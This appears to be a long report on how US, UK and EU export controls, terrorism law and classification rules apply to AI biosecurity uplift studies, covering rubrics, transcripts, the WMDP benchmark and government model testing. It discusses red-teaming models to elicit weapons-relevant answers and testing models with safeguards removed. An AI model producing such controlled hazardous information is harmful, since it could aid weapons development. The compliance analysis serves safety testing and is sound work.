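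The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military items, and the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers them. Before sharing a document, the firm has to answer four questions in order:

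1. Is it controlled technical data, meaning "technology" under the EAR or "technical data" under the ITAR?
2. If so, does an exclusion take it outside the regulations, for example because it is already published?
3. If not, who will receive it, and what nationality do they have?
4. Does a transfer to that nationality need a licence, and does a licence exception remove the need?

### Is it controlled technical data?

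*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, by three US lawyers (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025), explains that "technology" includes the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item on the Commerce Department's control list. Section 742.2 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 742* sets out which technology needs a licence because it could contribute to chemical or biological weapons.

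In biology, the section covers technology for producing or disposing of listed toxins, listed human, animal and plant pathogens, and some genetically modified microorganisms. Bloomfield and colleagues give Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza strain and ricin as examples. The section also covers technology for developing, making or using certain production equipment. A planning study like Reflection AI's could therefore produce EAR technology if the virus it studies is on the list.

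In chemistry, the section covers technology for producing or disposing of listed precursors, the ingredients and intermediates from which someone could make a chemical warfare agent. It goes further than the biology rules by also covering technology for plants that make these precursors, which includes overall design, the choice and purchase of equipment, supervision of construction or operation, staff training, and advice on specific problems. If participants plan how to produce a precursor at scale, a grader's comment on why their equipment would fail may closely resemble such advice. Exporting technology for developing some chemical detectors also requires a licence for many countries, even though detectors are defensive.

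Instructions for making a listed precursor are controlled even if the end product is harmless. A compound made from that precursor is controlled only if it is also on the list. A chemist who designs a proxy task should therefore check every intermediate, as well as the final product, against the list.

The US Munitions List, which defines the scope of the ITAR, includes chemical warfare agents and biological agents specifically designed or modified for military purposes. Under the ITAR, "technical data" is the information required to design, develop, produce or operate such an item. In general, a rubric about a precursor falls under the EAR, and a rubric about a military nerve agent falls under the ITAR.

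The EAR doesn't apply to items that the State Department exclusively controls. A firm that isn't sure which regulations cover a document can ask either the State Department or the Bureau of Industry and Security, but it should start with the State Department, which can formally decide whether an item is military. Under the Bureau's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the EAR, nobody may rely on the Bureau's classification of an item as a ruling that the EAR covers it.

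The sensitivity grade a team gives a file doesn't determine whether export controls apply to it. The threat memo in the example study is among the most sensitive documents, but it contains no procedures, so it may not be information necessary for producing anything. In that case it isn't technology, and the EAR doesn't cover it. A confidential checklist for destroying leftover samples of a listed pathogen is technology for disposal, although it would be of little use to an attacker. The firm therefore needs to record both the sensitivity grade and the export control status of each file.

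A document can also fall under the EAR without needing a licence. Items that the regulations cover but the list doesn't mention are labelled EAR99. An unpublished procedure for growing ordinary laboratory bacteria would probably be EAR99, and the firm could share it with most people.

### Why do confidential results usually fail the exclusions?

Section 734.7 of the EAR excludes "published" information, meaning information that is available to the public and can be passed on without restriction. It can be published through libraries, open conferences, unrestricted subscriptions or public websites. The ITAR similarly excludes information in the public domain and general scientific principles.

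The firm's reference protocol probably doesn't qualify, even if its expert built it entirely from public sources. In the sourdough example, the baker worked from published cookbooks, but her corrected protocol is unpublished. If she had copied one cookbook's recipe word for word, the firm could reasonably argue that the text was already public. That argument is much weaker for the rubric because most of its content isn't in the cookbooks.

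Sharing a document with trusted organisations doesn't count as publishing it either. People who receive Tier 2 material under the Frontier Model Forum's scheme, or data from IBBIS, can't freely pass it on, so any controlled technical data in it stays controlled.

Authors can send a manuscript to foreign co-authors, editors and journal reviewers if they intend to make it public once it is accepted. If the example study's draft paper includes the rubric as an appendix that the firm plans to remove before publication, this rule would cover the paper but probably not the appendix.

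Section 734.8 has a separate exclusion for fundamental research. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers haven't accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Technology that arises from such research is outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it. Once a researcher or company decides to restrict part of the results, the technology in that part becomes subject to the EAR.

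The regulations therefore conflict with the usual safety advice. Under both RAND's framework and the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, the firm would keep the rubric unpublished and so lose the exclusion for published material. It could escape the export rules by posting the rubric on a public website, but nobody in the field recommends that. As a result, teams that withhold their rubrics for safety have more paperwork than teams that publish them.

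Outside reviews of a draft can also affect the exclusion. The exclusion still applies if the sponsor reviews the draft only to check that the researchers haven't accidentally revealed the sponsor's proprietary information, or if publication is briefly delayed to protect a patent. A review that lets the sponsor remove hazardous findings goes beyond these allowances. In a study of a listed pathogen, review by an advisory board like Active Site's might also raise the question of whether the exclusion applies.

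A firm that wants a hazard review could voluntarily submit its research to the US government for one. The reviewed research counts as intended for publication when the researchers release it in line with the outcome. This protects only what they release, so anything they hold back is still controlled. If a restriction later ends, for example because the company lifts it after fixing its model, the results can qualify as fundamental research again.

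The exclusion covers what comes out of the research, but not controlled technology that someone supplies for the research. If the government partner gives the firm an unpublished production protocol to help it write the tasks, the protocol isn't exempt just because the study is academic.

### Who counts as a foreign recipient?

Under section 734.13, releasing technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. Talking to someone or letting them look at a screen can be a release, even if no file changes hands. For example, letting a British reviewer read the rubric in the firm's office is an export to the United Kingdom.

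The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* list who is exempt: US citizens, permanent residents, and protected persons such as refugees and people with asylum. Everyone else, including students and tourists, counts as a foreign national for this purpose. The firm therefore needs to know the immigration status of its participants as well as its staff, because a foreign student in the model group may receive controlled information from the model.

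The two regulations treat people with more than one nationality differently. Under the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security generally uses the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. Section 120.50 of the ITAR (as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile) treats a release as an export to every country where the person holds or has held citizenship, or holds permanent residency. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, written for its researchers, gives the same two rules.

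Suppose the British employee grew up as a Kenyan citizen and became British in 2020. Under the EAR, showing her a protocol is an export to the United Kingdom. Under the ITAR, it is an export to both the United Kingdom and Kenya, even if she gave up her Kenyan citizenship. A licence application that lists only the United Kingdom would therefore be incomplete under the ITAR.

The EAR's rule can also work against the employer. If the Indian employee becomes a permanent resident of Singapore while keeping his Indian citizenship, the firm has to treat him as Singaporean and may then need a licence. Asking about nationality only at hiring isn't enough, because an employee's status can change later.

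### Does the transfer need a licence?

For most listed pathogens, toxins and precursors, the EAR requires no licence on chemical and biological weapons grounds to share the related technology with nationals of Australia Group countries. The group's 43 members coordinate their export controls on chemical and biological items.

Until December 2023, exporting pathogens, toxins and the technology for them required a licence for every country. The Bureau of Industry and Security approved about 1,000 applications for Australia Group members in 2021 and denied none, according to its *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023). The Bureau concluded that these exports carried little risk and dropped the licence requirement for them.

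The United Kingdom is among the favoured countries in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2021), the table that sorts countries into groups. India joined the Australia Group on 19 January 2018, according to a rule in the Federal Register (2018) that also lists it in the matching country group. So the firm probably needs no EAR licence to show either employee a rubric about a listed pathogen or precursor, as long as neither has a later nationality or residency elsewhere. The firm should check the current table first, because the Bureau revises its country groups from time to time.

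The exceptions are two toxins for which the United States kept the licence requirement because of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Exporting technology for producing or disposing of them requires a licence for every country, including Britain. The regulation identifies these toxins only by their positions on the control list, which changed from items 14 and 15 in the 2023 rule to items 15 and 16 in section 742.2 by January 2026. A firm using a 2023 compliance checklist could therefore check for the wrong toxin.

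If a transfer needs a licence, the firm can look for a licence exception, which permits the transfer under stated conditions. By using an exception, the firm certifies that it meets those conditions, and it must keep records of the transfer. The Bureau of Industry and Security can suspend or revoke any exception without notice, under its *Part 740*. Bloomfield and colleagues point to an exception called GOV, which covers technology for official use by a foreign ministry, agency or international organisation that works with the United States or an allied government on biodefence or on stopping the spread of weapons. GOV might cover a foreign government institute that helps to evaluate a model, but it wouldn't cover a commercial grading firm.

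If no exception covers the export, the firm has to apply for a licence. The Bureau decides case by case whether the export would make a material contribution to chemical or biological weapons. The factors it considers include the recipient country's record on non-proliferation, the reliability of everyone involved, and whether the recipient can handle and store the items securely. A firm that can show who has access to its files and how it protects them should therefore have a stronger application. Approval can take a month or more, but one licence can cover repeated transfers to named people over several years.

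The ITAR is much stricter and requires authorisation for sharing technical data with almost any foreign person. Canada, Britain and Australia have some exemptions, but according to Bloomfield and colleagues these exclude controlled information about biological agents. Even an informal conversation about how a model could help someone produce a militarised agent may count as an export. The firm would need the State Department's approval for both of its foreign employees, which can also take a month or more.

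The table applies these rules to documents from the example study. It assumes that each employee has only one nationality and no green card.

| Document | Probable status | British employee | Indian employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task sheet copied from a public textbook | Published, so outside both regulations | No licence | No licence |
| Unpublished rubric for producing a listed pathogen | EAR technology | No licence | No licence |
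| Unpublished protocol for a listed chemical precursor | EAR technology | No licence | No licence |
| Grader's advice on a plant for that precursor | EAR technology | No licence | No licence |
| Unpublished protocol for one of the two excepted toxins | EAR technology | Licence | Licence |
| Transcript about producing a military agent | ITAR technical data | State Department authorisation | State Department authorisation |
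| Table of coded scores with numbered columns | Probably not technology | No licence | No licence |

Deciding which row a document belongs in is often the difficult step. Participants ask whatever they like, so a transcript may move from a listed pathogen to a military version of it within a few messages. Someone who can lawfully read everything, such as a US citizen, should sort the transcripts before either foreign employee sees them.

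### Files and colleagues abroad

Storing a file on a foreign server is normally an export. Section 734.18 makes an exception for encrypted files if they meet four conditions:

- The information is unclassified.
- The encryption is end to end, so that the file is never readable between the sender and the intended recipient, and no third party has the means to decrypt it.
- The encryption meets the US government standard FIPS 140-2 or its successors, or is at least as effective.
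- Nobody intentionally stores the file in a country under a US arms embargo.

The second condition rules out many ordinary cloud services, because the provider encrypts the firm's files but holds the keys. A third party can then decrypt the files, so a backup in Singapore is an export to Singapore. The backup would not be an export if only the firm held the key. Storage abroad could also be a problem under the earlier arrangement, in which the firm stores the encrypted rubric and the company holds the key, because the company may count as a third party. Splitting the key should be safer, but section 734.18 doesn't address split keys.

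The exception covers the file while it is encrypted. When a foreign recipient opens the file and reads it, the contents are released and the usual questions about nationality apply. Under section 734.19, anyone who provides a password or key knowing that this will lead to an unauthorised release needs the same authorisation as for the technology itself. The firm therefore can't avoid a licence requirement by sending the encrypted protocol and the password separately.

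For most of the firm's files, this exception matters only if the server is outside the Australia Group countries, because sending them to a server inside those countries wouldn't need a licence anyway. ITAR data may not be treated on the same terms, because section 120.50 of the ITAR counts some releases of previously encrypted technical data as exports in their own right.

Further rules apply if the firm sends study material to a partner in London whose staff come from several countries. Under the EAR, a British organisation makes a "deemed reexport" when it shows US technology to an employee from a third country. Section 734.20 permits this without further approval if the organisation was allowed to receive the technology and the employee's country would also have been allowed to receive it, as India usually would.

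For other nationalities, the partner may be able to rely on a security clearance from its own government, or on a package of screening, non-disclosure agreements and written security plans. But both options cover only permanent and regular employees. Contractors count as such only if they work for the organisation long-term, full time and exclusively. Graders often work for a few weeks and have other jobs, so a London partner would probably have to choose graders from favoured countries or apply for a licence. The partner must also comply with British export law.

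### Could testing a model count as helping to make a weapon?

The EAR also restricts what US persons do anywhere in the world. Section 734.5 covers their activities related to the proliferation of chemical and biological weapons, and their work on whole plants for making chemical weapons precursors. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that a US person needs authorisation for any service that they know "may assist or benefit" the design, development or production of biological weapons.

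This limit doesn't depend on a foreign recipient. A US citizen working alone could in theory fall under it by getting a model to describe how to modify a pathogen for use as a weapon. Bloomfield and colleagues think the limit shouldn't apply to red-teaming, because testing a model to prevent misuse is fundamentally different from developing a weapon. That seems the better reading, since a red-teamer who reports a weakness to the company isn't helping anyone's weapons programme. But in December 2025 they still considered this a grey area without explicit guidance from the Bureau, and feared the uncertainty could discourage researchers who don't want to risk prison over an untested interpretation.

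The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires a licence for exports to any country if they are destined for use in chemical or biological weapons. The Australia Group exemption therefore wouldn't protect a firm that knowingly passed a protocol to a weapons programme in a member state.

### Is a model's output controlled?

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a model may produce new controlled information when it combines public facts in ways that no single source does. They therefore reject the argument, which a developer might make, that whatever a model writes is already published because it learns mostly from public text. They note that this ability to combine facts makes models dangerous enough to need testing.

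This reasoning doesn't cover every answer. If the model reproduces a paragraph from an open-access journal, that paragraph is still published. General scientific background is unlikely to be information necessary for producing a listed item. The hard cases are answers that reorganise public steps, fill a gap or correct an error.

It seems risky for a developer to rely on the further argument that a public chatbot's answers are available to everyone because anyone can ask the same question. The examples in section 734.7 are texts that already exist, such as library books or web pages, and an answer that nobody has asked for doesn't exist yet. The argument is weaker still in an uplift study that uses an unreleased model or one without safeguards, because the public can't get that model's answers.

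The cautious course is to treat a novice's transcript about a listed item as controlled until someone eligible has read it. A protocol that can't work is arguably not necessary for producing anything, so it may not be technology. But the firm relies on an expert grader to find the errors, so it can't use them to decide who may grade the transcript.

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the company that developed or deployed a public model could be making a deemed export when the model gives controlled biological information to a foreign citizen. In the example study, the company could therefore be an exporter whenever a foreign participant in the model group asks the model a question. Before the first session, the company and the firm should agree which of them checks participants' status and which applies for any licence.

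### What did the makers of WMDP leave out?

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark is an example of researchers taking export law into account before publishing. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, developed it with Scale AI and a consortium of more than twenty academic institutions, technical consultants and industry partners. Its 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity are meant to measure how much hazardous knowledge a model has and to test "unlearning" methods, which try to remove that knowledge.

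According to the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, the team that built the benchmark followed US export control law closely, including the ITAR, with advice from lawyers. The team also wrote its questions about proxy information, which is close to hazardous knowledge, correlated with it or a component of it, but shouldn't help an attacker. Experts then reviewed the questions, and the team kept any that the experts judged especially hazardous out of the public dataset.

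The announcement doesn't distinguish questions the experts rejected as dangerous from any the lawyers rejected. Another team can copy the order of work, with expert review and legal advice before release, but can't learn from the announcement which questions the lawyers would allow to be released.

Filtering makes the public questions easier to share, because anyone may download them, but makes the withheld questions harder to share. The Center for AI Safety used the withheld questions to check that unlearning the public ones also removed a model's knowledge of the withheld ones. Because the withheld questions are unpublished, the exclusion for published information doesn't cover any controlled technical data in them, and the team has to consider a colleague's nationality before sharing them.

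Multiple-choice questions are also easier to clear than most study material, because each question tests one fact and its author can choose a safer related fact instead. A reference protocol for a dangerous step, however, has to include that step. Uplift researchers can similarly choose a safer proxy task, but substitution helps less once they have decided to test the real procedure.

### Do the rules get in the way of safety testing?

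Bloomfield and two fellow lawyers argue that export controls meant to prevent biological weapons may be making them more likely. Many leading biosecurity experts are foreign nationals, and few companies specialise in evaluations. Developers often have only weeks to test a model before release, but an export authorisation can take a month or more, and a single evaluation may need several from two agencies. A company can then delay its release while competitors go ahead, test only with US citizens and lose expertise, or risk breaking the law. The lawyers worry that some companies will cut back on biosecurity testing.

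Bloomfield and colleagues report that OpenAI made a similar complaint in a submission to the White House on 27 October 2025, listing export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". OpenAI asked the government for general authorisations that would let AI companies test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without applying for individual licences.

The argument is stronger for the ITAR than for the EAR. Bloomfield and colleagues take their examples of foreign experts from Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and acknowledge that the EAR's treatment of Australia Group countries may be enough for many companies. Since the 2023 change, the EAR mostly affects people from other countries and work on the two excepted toxins. The Bureau's record from 2021, with about 1,000 approvals and no denials, also suggests that applicants from allied countries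 had to wait but were rarely refused. But those applications were for exports in general, and the Bureau might look harder at a request to share transcripts about weapons.

There is little evidence about how often export controls have changed a test. Bloomfield and colleagues don't describe a company that cancelled an evaluation or dropped a foreign expert because of them, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in lighter regulation. But companies that restricted their teams to US citizens would have little reason to announce it, so the lack of public cases doesn't show that the problem is small.

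Bloomfield and colleagues also see a benefit in the current rules. A company that may be liable if its public model gives controlled information to foreign users has a reason to test for this before release. A reform that removed this liability could weaken that incentive. OpenAI's request, at least as Bloomfield and colleagues describe it, is for permission to test, which a government could grant while still holding companies liable for what their models output after release.

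They propose two changes. First, the agencies could issue guidance without altering the regulations. The guidance would confirm that genuine evaluations serve national security, explain which licences to use, promise faster decisions by a guaranteed deadline, and state that evaluators don't need a licence under the limit on US persons. That last point would probably help the firm in the example study most, because the firm can't remove the uncertainty by choosing different staff.

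The second change would create a licence exception under the EAR and a matching exemption under the ITAR for approved organisations that evaluate models or develop safeguards. To prevent abuse, the agencies could limit both to foreign nationals from low-risk countries, require biosecurity rules and staff screening, and carry out audits. Bloomfield and colleagues want the agencies to address chemical, radiological and nuclear testing at the same time, because companies usually test for all of these together.

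One of their suggested conditions would require organisations to keep evaluation records for government inspection. If those records included every transcript and rubric, firms would have to keep the files a thief would most want in order to qualify for the exemption. The agencies could reduce this risk by asking only for a log of who received which document, when and under what authority. Auditors would then have to trust the firm's description of each file or read the file before it is deleted.

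## Which other laws restrict holding or passing on the material?

Suppose the evaluation firm in the example study opens a London office and moves its British and Indian employees there. US export law still applies to the rubric they bring with them, but the firm must also obey British export law, which works differently. Under British terrorism law, simply possessing some documents can be a crime.

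### British and European export rules

Under the US deemed-export rule, showing a file to a foreign colleague in the same office can be an export. British law has no such rule. The UK government's *Export controls applying to academic research* states that a recipient's nationality doesn't determine whether export controls apply, and that a transfer to a foreign national entirely within the UK isn't an export. The firm can therefore hand the rubric to its Indian employee in London without a British licence. But if the British employee flies to Lisbon and opens it there, he has exported it to Portugal, even if nobody else sees it.

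Transfers within the UK need a licence only if the technology is for use in weapons of mass destruction outside the UK. *Exporting military or dual-use technology* (2021), a second piece of UK government guidance, says the definition of technology is very broad in such cases.

That guidance also covers everyday sharing. Before emailing controlled technology, the sender has to find out where the recipient is. Automatic forwarding can cause an accidental export, for instance if a grader on leave has her email forwarded to a colleague abroad. Reading a controlled document aloud to someone overseas counts as a transfer, as does sharing it on screen or describing it in enough detail to convey much the same information.

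Whether the firm needs a British licence to use a shared folder depends on where the readers are. It could store the rubric in Singapore without a licence if people open it only in the UK. If a colleague in Delhi can open everything in the folder, the firm needs a licence before saving the rubric in that folder. If staff have to grant her access first, the firm should get the licence before they do so. The firm remains responsible when it lets a cloud provider manage access, and it needs a licence if the provider's overseas staff will intentionally have access to controlled files.

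Encryption helps less in Britain than under the EAR, because a transfer overseas needs a licence whether or not the file is encrypted. Taking an encrypted laptop that holds a controlled protocol out of the country therefore requires a licence.

EU export law also depends on location. The European Union (2021) controls electronic transmission of dual-use technology to places outside its customs territory. *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (European Commission, 2021), which is non-binding guidance for research organisations, defines exports to include making a file available to someone outside the EU and describing technology over the telephone. A visiting researcher from outside the EU can read controlled technology on an EU campus without an export taking place, but taking it home is an export and requires a licence beforehand. Most transfers between member states need no authorisation,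 except for items on a separate list.

EU rules are less clear on cloud storage and business travel. The regulation's preamble suggests general licences or common interpretations for transmissions to a cloud, but doesn't supply them. The Commission advises that employees who open controlled files on a trip abroad generally need a licence before they travel, but some member states consider mainly whether anyone else will have access. A firm with an EU office would need to ask the authority in the country where the office is located.

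### Public information and basic research

Britain and the EU exempt information in the public domain, basic scientific research, and the minimum information needed for a patent application. All three exemptions appear in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/2199* (2019), an earlier version of the EU control list.

Information is in the public domain if it is available with no restrictions other than copyright on passing it on. The British guidance excludes material that requires a password or membership. The Commission accepts a fee or registration if anyone can pay or register, but not a system in which the owner decides on each request. Files that IBBIS releases to approved applicants would therefore not be in the public domain under either interpretation.

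British export controls are less favourable than the EAR to authors who intend to publish. Sending controlled research overseas for peer review requires a licence, although the requirement ends once the work is published.

The Commission warns that publishing controlled technology without authorisation could break the law. In its example, a researcher wants to publish an article on a controlled type of signal analyser in an American journal. A general EU authorisation covers exporting that technology to the United States, but he can't use it because he knows that people in other countries will be able to read the article. He has to discuss omitting or restricting the controlled passages with the national authority, or apply for a licence. So a European firm couldn't safely avoid export controls by posting its rubric online, as a US firm might under the EAR.

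An uplift study also fits the basic-research exemption poorly. Basic research is done to learn about fundamental principles, with no specific practical aim, whereas a company commissions an uplift study to decide whether a model is safe to release. British and EU officials use a nine-level scale of technological maturity as a guide. In Britain, research at levels 1 to 3 is more likely to qualify. The Commission generally accepts levels 1 and 2, considers 3 and 4 case by case, and rejects anything higher. It also treats industry funding, especially from a sponsor who can review drafts, as a sign that research may not be basic.

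However, much of the study material may not be controlled. EU controls apply only to the specific information that makes it possible to develop, produce or use a listed item. General descriptions of a process and diagrams without detailed data usually don't qualify. The controls probably wouldn't cover a novice's vague plan, but they probably would cover an expert's corrected protocol for producing a listed pathogen.

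The table compares the rules for such a protocol, assuming it is unpublished and the firm has no reason to suspect anyone of building a weapon.

| Event | US (EAR) | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign colleague reads it in the office | Deemed export; licence depends on nationality | Not an export | Not an export |
| The authors send it abroad for peer review before publishing it in full | Excluded if they intend to publish | Licence | Authorisation |
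| The firm stores it on a foreign server | Not an export if encrypted under set conditions | Not an export if opened only in the UK | Depends on national practice |
| The firm posts it on a public website | No longer controlled | No longer controlled once public | Posting it may need authorisation |

Breaking British export law can carry a prison sentence of up to ten years. A firm with offices in more than one country has to satisfy each country's rules, and a British licence wouldn't replace one that the United States requires.

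### Can possession or instruction be a crime?

Section 58 of Britain's *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since April 2019, the offence has also covered viewing such information on the internet. Prosecutors don't have to show that the person meant to help a terrorist, because the wording concerns the kind of information, not the person's plans. A detailed rubric for a dangerous step could well qualify.

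A person charged under section 58 has a defence if they had a reasonable excuse. The Act gives three examples:

- They didn't know, and had no reason to believe, that the document contained such information.
- They acted for the purposes of journalism.
- They acted for the purposes of academic research.

The academic-research example should help a university team. It is less certain to help a commercial firm that an AI company pays to test a product, because section 58 doesn't define academic research. But the Act's list of reasonable excuses isn't exhaustive, so the firm could argue that safety testing is one, whether or not it is academic. That argument seems strong for a properly supervised study, but it depends on how a court would read the section.

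A grader has a good reason to hold the rubric while she is marking. If she finds a copy on her home computer two years later and keeps it, her earlier work won't necessarily excuse her. A participant who takes his plan home as a souvenir is in a weaker position, because he never needed a copy outside the session. An administrator who looks after an encrypted backup may have no reason to know what it contains, which is the first of the Act's examples.

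Section 58 could also affect the internet-only group. In a London study of the actual threat, these participants would search for the kind of material the section covers, and some might download it. The firm should give them written limits on what to look for and tell them to search only on study computers. That would make it easier to separate what they viewed for the study from anything they looked up on their own.

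US law on instruction depends much more on intent. Within hours of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, a recipe for a similar bomb appeared online, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). Congress spent years debating how to punish such instruction without violating the First Amendment's free-speech protections. The resulting provision, section 842(p) of title 18, covers teaching or demonstrating how to make or use a weapon of mass destruction, and distributing information about doing so. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

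Teaching or distributing the information is a crime under section 842(p) only if the person intends it to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. Both conditions were still in the U.S. Code's *18 USC 842* in July 2026. An expert who writes a rubric so that a company can block dangerous answers has neither the intent nor the knowledge. Removing a few steps from the rubric wouldn't be a defence for someone who had either, because the provision covers information about making a weapon "in whole or in part".

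Because of the knowledge condition, staff who read transcripts need to act when a participant reveals a real intention to cause harm. Suppose a participant tells the model that he wants to poison his former colleagues, and a facilitator sees the message. If she believes him and still sends him comments on how to improve his plan, she may be giving instruction to someone whose intention she knows. She should end his session, withhold the comments and report him. A participant may also be joking, or role-playing an attacker as instructed, without intending harm, so the study's instructions should make clear which statements belong to the exercise.

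Section 842(p) applies to companies as well as individuals, but it doesn't mention AI models. If a model explains a procedure to a participant, someone could argue that the company has taught that procedure. The prosecution would still need to prove intent or knowledge, which would be difficult for an ordinary safety test. It is uncertain how the First Amendment would limit a prosecution over published material. The Congressional Research Service describes a Supreme Court rule that protects general advocacy of crime unless it is intended and likely to produce imminent crime. However, it notes that later decisions may allow more room to punish instructing particular people in a specific offence.

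The US weapons offences mostly concern physical things. Section 175 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to knowingly develop, acquire or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon. A written protocol is none of these, but someone who gives one to a foreign state or an organisation could still commit the offence by knowingly helping it obtain such a weapon.

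A separate part of section 175, relevant to laboratory trials, prohibits possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that isn't reasonably justified by protective work, genuine research or another peaceful purpose. A team that uses harmless bacteria as a proxy has little to worry about, but one working with a dangerous agent should be able to explain why it needs that agent and that amount.

The chemical weapons offence, 18 U.S.C. § 229, has a broader rule that forbids knowingly assisting or inducing any person "in any way" to develop, acquire or use a chemical weapon, not just a state or an organisation. *18 U.S.C. § 229F (Definitions)* excludes toxic chemicals and their precursors from the definition of a chemical weapon if they are intended for a permitted purpose and their type and quantity fit that purpose.

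| Law | What it covers | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK section 58 | Recording, possessing or viewing online information useful to a terrorist | No terrorist purpose needed; reasonable excuse is a defence | 15 years |
| US section 842(p) | Teaching or distributing information on making or using a weapon | Intent that it be used for a violent federal crime, or knowledge that the recipient intends this | 20 years |
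| US section 175, main offence | Biological weapons, and helping a state or organisation obtain them | Knowing conduct, for use as a weapon | Life |
| US section 175, possession | Agents without a reasonable peaceful justification | Knowing possession | 10 years |
| US section 229 | Chemical weapons, and helping anyone obtain them | Knowing conduct | Any term of years; death or life if someone dies |

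An ordinary uplift study is unlikely to meet the intent requirements in the US laws. Section 58 is the greater concern, especially for individuals who keep copies, because they would need to explain why they had them.

### Which records would show a legitimate purpose?

None of these criminal laws lists the records that would satisfy a court. Their wording does suggest what investigators would want to know, namely why each person had a document and whether anyone knew of a plan to misuse it. The firm in the example study could keep:

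- a dated study plan, written before the tasks, that explains why the study needs hazardous material
- the contract with the company, the ethics approval, and a letter from the government partner confirming that it knows about the study
- an assignment letter for every reader, based on the approved access request
- the participants' instructions and signed consent forms
- a log of worrying statements by participants and what staff did about them
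- the statements that departing readers signed about their copies

The plan and the letters are stronger evidence if they date from before the work began, because anyone can write an innocent explanation after the police make contact. Records from outside the firm are also more convincing than its own.

The British government is more specific about export records. Its compliance inspectors ask for a description of the technology and its control list entry, the destination and recipient, the person who made the transfer, and the date. The firm can record all of this without copying any of the protocol into the log.

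Like the access log, the other records should identify files only by number. A grader could then show her assignment letter to a police officer or a customs official without disclosing what she is marking.

### Can privately written material become classified?

A US official can't classify a document merely because it is dangerous. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets uniform rules for classifying national security information, including information about defence against transnational terrorism. The order covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for the government. An authorised official must also decide that releasing the information could damage national security.

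The order is still in force. In *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), the director of the Information Security Oversight Office said that it defines the rules for information marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. The post announced changes to the appeals procedure that the director signed on 17 August 2026.

An expert with no government contract and no access to classified information might write a reference protocol at home, using published papers. Officials can't classify it under the order, because the government doesn't own or control it and she didn't write it for the government. They could ask her not to publish it, and export controls and criminal law might still restrict what she does with it.

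If the same expert writes the same protocol under a contract with a government agency, she is producing it for the government, so an authorised official can classify it even if every fact in it comes from a public library. She might then lose the right to keep her drafts or reuse the protocol in a later study. Before starting work, she should ask the agency in writing whether it expects to classify the result and who will own the drafts.

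The example study falls between these cases. The rubric starts out as private material because the firm writes it for the company, but a government partner is also involved. The government probably couldn't classify the rubric just because it received a copy, but it might be able to if the agreement gives it ownership or control, or if the partner commissions part of the work.

The threat memo is more likely to cause trouble. If the partner tells the firm something classified and the firm repeats it in the memo, the memo contains classified information, no matter who wrote it. Employees without clearances could no longer read it. The firm could avoid this by asking the partner for unclassified advice and keeping any classified briefing out of its own files.

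Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered agencies in June 2026 to create a classified process for benchmarking AI models. The agencies will use it to decide which models are capable enough in cybersecurity to qualify for voluntary government review. The process doesn't cover biology or chemistry, but a contractor who writes test questions for a similar programme in those fields should expect that the government may classify the questions.

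An author whose work has been classified can seek its release. Members of the public can request a mandatory declassification review, and people inside the system can challenge a classification. An interagency panel of experts and senior officials makes the final decision on appeals from both procedures. Neither procedure would be fast enough for a firm that needs its rubric back for a model release a month away.

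The Atomic Energy Act can restrict nuclear weapons data no matter who writes it, even a private expert working alone without government money. A team therefore can't assume that its rules for a privately written biology rubric are enough for a nuclear one, and should get legal advice before anyone starts writing the nuclear rubric.

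## What happens when the material is shared with a government?

The government partner in the example study is due to receive the final report, but its officials may also ask for the rubric, the transcripts or some graded submissions. Once they hold a copy, public-records and freedom-of-information laws apply to it, and the firm can't override those laws by contract. The laws and what government bodies usually ask for both differ between countries.

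### What do governments receive today?

In the United States, AI companies deal mainly with a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By late October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

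The centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Taking part is voluntary.

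Under these agreements, companies mainly give the government access to a model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. The government then runs its own tests and produces its own transcripts. NIST doesn't mention companies sending in rubrics or submissions from their uplift studies, and the full agreements don't appear to be public. A company's model-access agreement may not cover sending such files.

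In return, the companies get information they can use to improve their products. The public has been getting less information. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models. A senator wrote to two White House officials about these reports, according to the Office of Senator Budd (2026). HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* describes the centre as still not publishing in November, though this is an aggregator's summary and so weaker evidence.

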